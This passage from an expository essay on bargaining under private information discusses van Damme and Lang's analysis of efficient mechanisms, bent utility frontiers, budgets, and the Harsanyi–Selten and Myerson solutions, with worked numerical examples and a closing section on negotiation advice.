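Now add a compromise B worth 0.7 to each party, so that A gives (1, 0), B gives (0.7, 0.7) and C gives (0, 1), and the frontier bends at B. A coin toss between A and C is worth only 0.5 to each party, so both do worse than under B, even though A and C are each efficient. The coin toss can therefore serve as a joint punishment, which is unavailable when the frontier is straight.

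Van Damme and Lang's example uses it. Each party is weak or strong, and a strong party also has a label, 1 or 2. Outside options are never worth more than 0.5. The parties' types are almost perfectly opposed, for example with these probabilities:

| Types | Probability | Outcome | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 strong, party 2 weak | 46% | A with chance 1/6, otherwise B | (0.75, 0.583) |
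| Party 1 weak, party 2 strong | 46% | C with chance 1/6, otherwise B | (0.583, 0.75) |
| Both weak | 4% | B | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Both strong, same label | 2% | C | (0, 1) |
| Both strong, different labels | 2% | A | (1, 0) |

Every outcome in the table is on the frontier. A strong party has an expected utility of 0.73 if it is honest and 0.69 if it claims to be weak. It also gains nothing by reporting the other label. A weak party expects 0.593 if it is honest. If it claims to be strong, it usually meets a strong opponent whose label it can't predict, so it faces an even chance of A or C and expects 0.52. As the chance that both are strong or both are weak shrinks to zero, the strong type's expected utility approaches 3/4 and the weak type's approaches 7/12.

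The labels randomize between A and C, as a coin toss would. They need not correspond to any difference in outside options or beliefs, so two strong types might differ only in name. If the mechanism itself tossed a coin to choose between A and C, that lottery would be off the frontier and the mechanism would count as inefficient. It counts as efficient only because the parties' types determine the choice in advance. If two strong parties learned that both were strong, but not each other's labels, they would both want to switch to B. A weak party that expected this would claim to be strong.

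I find it natural to read this as a weakness in the counterexample.

 

Efficiency after the fact is also a weak requirement when the frontier bends. Suppose there are two equally likely, independent types, and a rule selects A when the reports match and C when they differ. The rule gives neither party a reason to lie and always selects an outcome on the frontier, but everyone would vote beforehand to replace it with B, so it isn't durable in Holmstrom and Myerson's sense. On a straight frontier every efficient mechanism is durable, because any change that one party wants is bad for the other.

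A bend alone doesn't let an efficient agreement respond to outside options. If the types are independent, the earlier argument still rules out a response. Van Damme and Lang prove that a response is also impossible if one party has only two types. Honesty by party 1 then requires the types to be correlated in one direction and honesty by party 2 requires the opposite, which leaves only independence.

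### What money changes

When money moves freely and utility is quasi-linear, the frontier is a straight line and the main theorem applies. Suppose each outside option in the running example is privately either 2 or 4. If both parties knew both values, Nash's solution would give (6, 6) when both were 2, and (7, 5) when party 1's was 4 and party 2's was 2. When the values are private, every efficient mechanism must choose B and give each party an expected utility that doesn't depend on its type. One such mechanism has party 1 always pay 1, which gives (6, 6).

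The same holds for a sale that everyone knows is worthwhile. If a buyer values a painting at $50 and its owner privately values it at between $20 and $40, efficient trade requires an expected price of at least $40 for every owner, even one who would have sold for $20.

The last section described bets that use correlated types to remove such rents. Those bets need an outsider to cover the difference between what one party loses and what the other receives. Van Damme and Lang point out that McAfee and Reny's result for bilateral trade holds only if the payments don't have to balance.

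Limited money can leave a bend in the frontier, and with it some room for a response, unless both parties' favourites are utilitarian. If only party 1's favourite, A, is utilitarian, the frontier has a flatter part on which party 1 gives up all its money and C has some chance. Van Damme and Lang prove that no efficient mechanism that both parties would join can respond to outside options if

b₁ > (v₁(A) + b₂)/π − b₂,

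where b₁ and b₂ are the budgets and π is the lowest probability that any type of party 1 gives to any type of party 2. They set v₁(C) and v₂(A) to zero.

To see where this comes from, suppose that the mechanism uses the flatter part for some pair of types. Some type of party 1 then has at least a chance π of getting less than v₁(A). Otherwise it gets at most v₁(A) plus all the money. Its expected utility is therefore less than

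v₁(A) + (1 − π)(b₁ + b₂).

But party 1 can keep b₁ by walking away, and would do so if b₁ is above the bound. The mechanism must therefore stay on the straight part of the frontier, where the main theorem applies.

The bound can be large. In the running example with only alternatives A and C and no money for party 2, party 1 needs more than $20 if party 2 has two equally likely types, and more than $100 if some type has a probability of only 10%. With known outside options of 2, $8 was enough. A party that knows the other's type rejects any outcome worse than walking away, but one that doesn't may accept a small risk of a bad outcome for a good deal otherwise.

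An example in which party 1 has a budget of $1 and party 2 has no money shows the difference. A is worth 1 to party 1 and nothing to party 2, while C is worth 0.4 to party 2 and nothing to party 1. Before counting money, disagreement is worth 0.2 to a strong party and 0.1 to a weak one. The types have the same probabilities as in the previous table.

| Reports | Alternative | Party 1 keeps | Utilities |
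|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 strong, party 2 weak | A | $0.28 | (1.28, 0.72) |
| Party 1 weak, party 2 strong | A | $0.22 | (1.22, 0.78) |
| Both weak | A | $0.25 | (1.25, 0.75) |
| Both strong, same label | C | $0 | (0, 1.40) |
| Both strong, different labels | A | $1 | (2, 0) |

Party 1 expects 1.258 if strong and 1.222 if weak, while party 2 expects 0.774 if strong and 0.722 if weak. Neither party gains by lying about its type, though a strong party 1 comes close, since it would expect 1.248 if it claimed to be weak. More generally, suppose party 1 keeps x when only it is strong, y when only party 2 is strong, and (x + y)/2 when both are weak. The example then works whenever 0.2 < y < x < 0.3, as long as the parties' types match rarely enough. The theorem would exclude such a mechanism only if party 1 had more than $25.

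If neither favourite is utilitarian, no finite budgets are guaranteed to be enough, because excluding both outer parts of the frontier in the same way would require each party to have much more money than the other, which is impossible. Suppose the compromise, B, is worth 0.7 to each party and both have the same budget b. When exactly one party is strong, the parties choose B and the weak one pays the strong one $0.10. When both are weak, they choose B without a payment. When both are strong, their labels select A or C, and whoever gets their favourite also takes all the money, as efficiency requires. With the same probabilities as before, a strong party expects b + 0.776 and a weak one b + 0.608, and honesty is best for both.

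This works whether b is $10 or $10 million. With $10 million each, however, two strong parties would be staking their entire fortunes on their labels, and they would accept that only if they were indifferent to risk.

### Equal treatment, dictated terms and equal gains

Suppose a mediator wants a rule that is efficient and treats the two parties alike. If the problem is symmetric and the frontier is straight, the value of the game must be the same for both, so every type's expected payoff is what it would get from a fair coin toss between the parties' favourite outcomes. In the dollar example, the mediator can toss the coin without the parties revealing their attitudes to risk.

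A party with all the bargaining power faces a related limit. Suppose party 1 can dictate the rules in the running example, money moves freely, and party 2's outside option is either 2 or 4. Party 1 would like to leave each type of party 2 with exactly its outside option, but no efficient mechanism lets party 2's utility depend on its type. Party 1 therefore has to leave party 2 with 4 whatever its type, and keeps 8. Sergei Severinov showed in 2008 that a party that dictates the rules can usually take the whole surplus when there are at least three parties and their types are correlated.

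Party 1 may then prefer an inefficient rule. If party 2's outside option is 4 with a probability of 10%, and party 1's is 2, a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 2 gives party 1 an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. That is more than party 1 gets under the efficient rule, but the parties fail to agree 10% of the time.

Equal gains are even harder to combine with efficiency. When outside options are known and the parties can freely transfer money, they can always choose the utilitarian alternative and split the gain over disagreement equally. When outside options are private, van Damme and Lang require every type of both parties to expect the same gain. A party's expected utility must then rise one-for-one with its outside option, but efficiency requires it not to rise at all.

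With independent types, the conflict is so extreme that only two parties with the lowest possible outside options can ever agree. If a party with outside option x claims to have any higher option y, it gets the same as type y would, except that disagreement is worth y − x less to it. When type y's expected utility is y − x higher than type x's, this lie is deterred only if type y always ends in disagreement.

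Suppose each party's outside option is equally likely to be 0.1 (a weak party) or 0.4 (a strong party), and an agreement is worth a total of 1. A fair split gives each party 0.5, so a weak party gains 0.4 and a strong one gains 0.1. The best rule that gives both types equal gains allows an agreement only when both parties are weak. When a weak party meets a strong one, there is no agreement, and the weak party pays the strong one 0.2. Both types then gain 0.1 on average, which is the same as under the fair split for a strong party but 0.3 less for a weak one.

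### Solutions that respond and waste

The two best-known extensions of Nash's theory to private information accept some inefficiency. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed one in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). Where Nash multiplies the two parties' gains over disagreement, they multiply the gains of all types of both parties, each raised to the power of that type's probability.

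In the dollar example, let each party be cautious (0.45) or neutral (0.25) with equal probability, independently of the other. Among incentive-compatible rules, the one with the largest product is:

| Types | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Both neutral | A fair coin toss for the dollar |
| One cautious, one neutral | The cautious party wins with probability 62.5% |
| Both cautious | Disagreement, with 25 cents each |

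A cautious party expects 0.5375 and a neutral one 0.4375, whereas each would expect 0.5 from a fair coin toss. Compared with the coin toss, the cautious party's gain over disagreement rises from 0.05 to 0.0875 and the neutral party's falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, so the product of their gains rises from 0.0125 to about 0.0164.

*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) derives another solution from three axioms. One of them, the random-dictatorship axiom, concerns problems in which giving each party an equal chance of dictating the terms would be efficient. Myerson also characterises his solutions as incentive-compatible mechanisms that are both efficient and equitable in "virtual utility", which exaggerates the difference between a type and the types that would be tempted to imitate it (Salamanca, 2018, *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games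 with Incomplete Information*).

In the dollar example, this gives the same rule as Harsanyi and Selten's. A neutral party is tempted to imitate a cautious one, so the cautious party's 25 cents count as 0.5 instead of 0.45. When a cautious party meets a neutral one, their virtual outside options are 0.5 and 0.25, which leaves 0.25 to share. The cautious party gets half of this on top of its 0.5, for a total of 0.625. When two cautious parties meet, their virtual outside options add up to 1, so disagreement is as good as giving one of them the dollar.

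In real utility, the outcome is inefficient when two cautious parties fail to agree, because each would rather toss a coin worth 0.5 than take 25 cents worth 0.45. By then they can see that both are cautious. If they toss the coin, the rule fails because a neutral party gains by claiming to be cautious. It would win 62.5% of the time against a neutral opponent and half the time against a cautious one, so it would expect 0.5625 instead of 0.4375. Van Damme and Lang conclude that neither solution is viable when the parties can renegotiate.

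Myerson recognised the problem and gave the example of a firm that endures a strike to show that it can't pay high wages. As soon as the strike begins, the union knows the firm can't pay, and both sides would prefer to settle at a low wage. Myerson still defended inefficient mechanisms, but van Damme and Lang found his argument unconvincing.

Much depends on whether the parties can still negotiate after they disagree. A firm and a union can on the first day of a strike, but a seller who has turned to another buyer can't return to the first, and two people who have each spent their 25 cents have nothing left to renegotiate. Parties can also sign contracts that end the negotiations. In Pęski (2019), *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms*, Alice and Bob divide a cake that is part chocolate and part strawberry. Bob's tastes are known, but Alice's are private.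 They take turns proposing mechanisms, and an accepted mechanism is binding.

As the delay between offers shrinks, Bob ends up offering Alice the menu of divisions that is best for him among those that give each type of Alice at least what she would get if he knew her tastes. The result is efficient ex ante but not ex post. So bargainers who could have chosen an efficient procedure choose a wasteful one, provided they can't reopen the deal. Pęski contrasts this with work by Bruno Strulovici in which an accepted offer is only the starting point for further talks, so the uninformed party can't use inefficient offers to separate the types. In both models the private information concerns the value of agreements, not outside options, but commitment plays the same role as in Pratt and Zeckhauser's case for accepting waste.

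Even if the parties can commit to a rule, they may disagree about which one. Before learning their types, both would choose the coin toss, worth 0.5 on average, over the Harsanyi–Selten rule, worth 0.4875. Once they know their types, a cautious party prefers the Harsanyi–Selten rule, while a neutral one still prefers the coin toss.

### Advice to negotiators

Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) advises negotiators to improve their best alternative to a negotiated agreement because a better alternative gives them more power. Theory mostly supports this advice when outside options are known. In the running example, raising party 1's outside option from 2 to 4 increases its share under Nash's solution from 6 to 7.

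Under an efficient mechanism with a straight frontier, a private improvement in party 1's outside option doesn't raise its average share. Party 2 can't distinguish a party 1 that has a better alternative from one that only claims to, so both get the same on average. The improvement still leaves party 1 better off if the talks fail, and it can raise party 1's share if the procedure sometimes ends in disagreement.

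The theorem holds the distribution of types fixed, so an efficient mechanism may still favour a party whose outside options are known to be good on average. A firm in an industry with many buyers might therefore get better terms than one in an industry with few, even if neither can prove what its next-best offer is.

If the parties can prove their outside options, the difficulty disappears, because the terms can depend on those options. A job candidate with a written rival offer, for example, can ask for a salary that depends on it, and the employer needn't take the claim on trust. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, study bargainers whose private information becomes verifiable by the time they carry out the agreement. They find that, under mild conditions, if the limit of their bargaining game as frictions vanish is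 interim efficient, it belongs to Myerson's solution.
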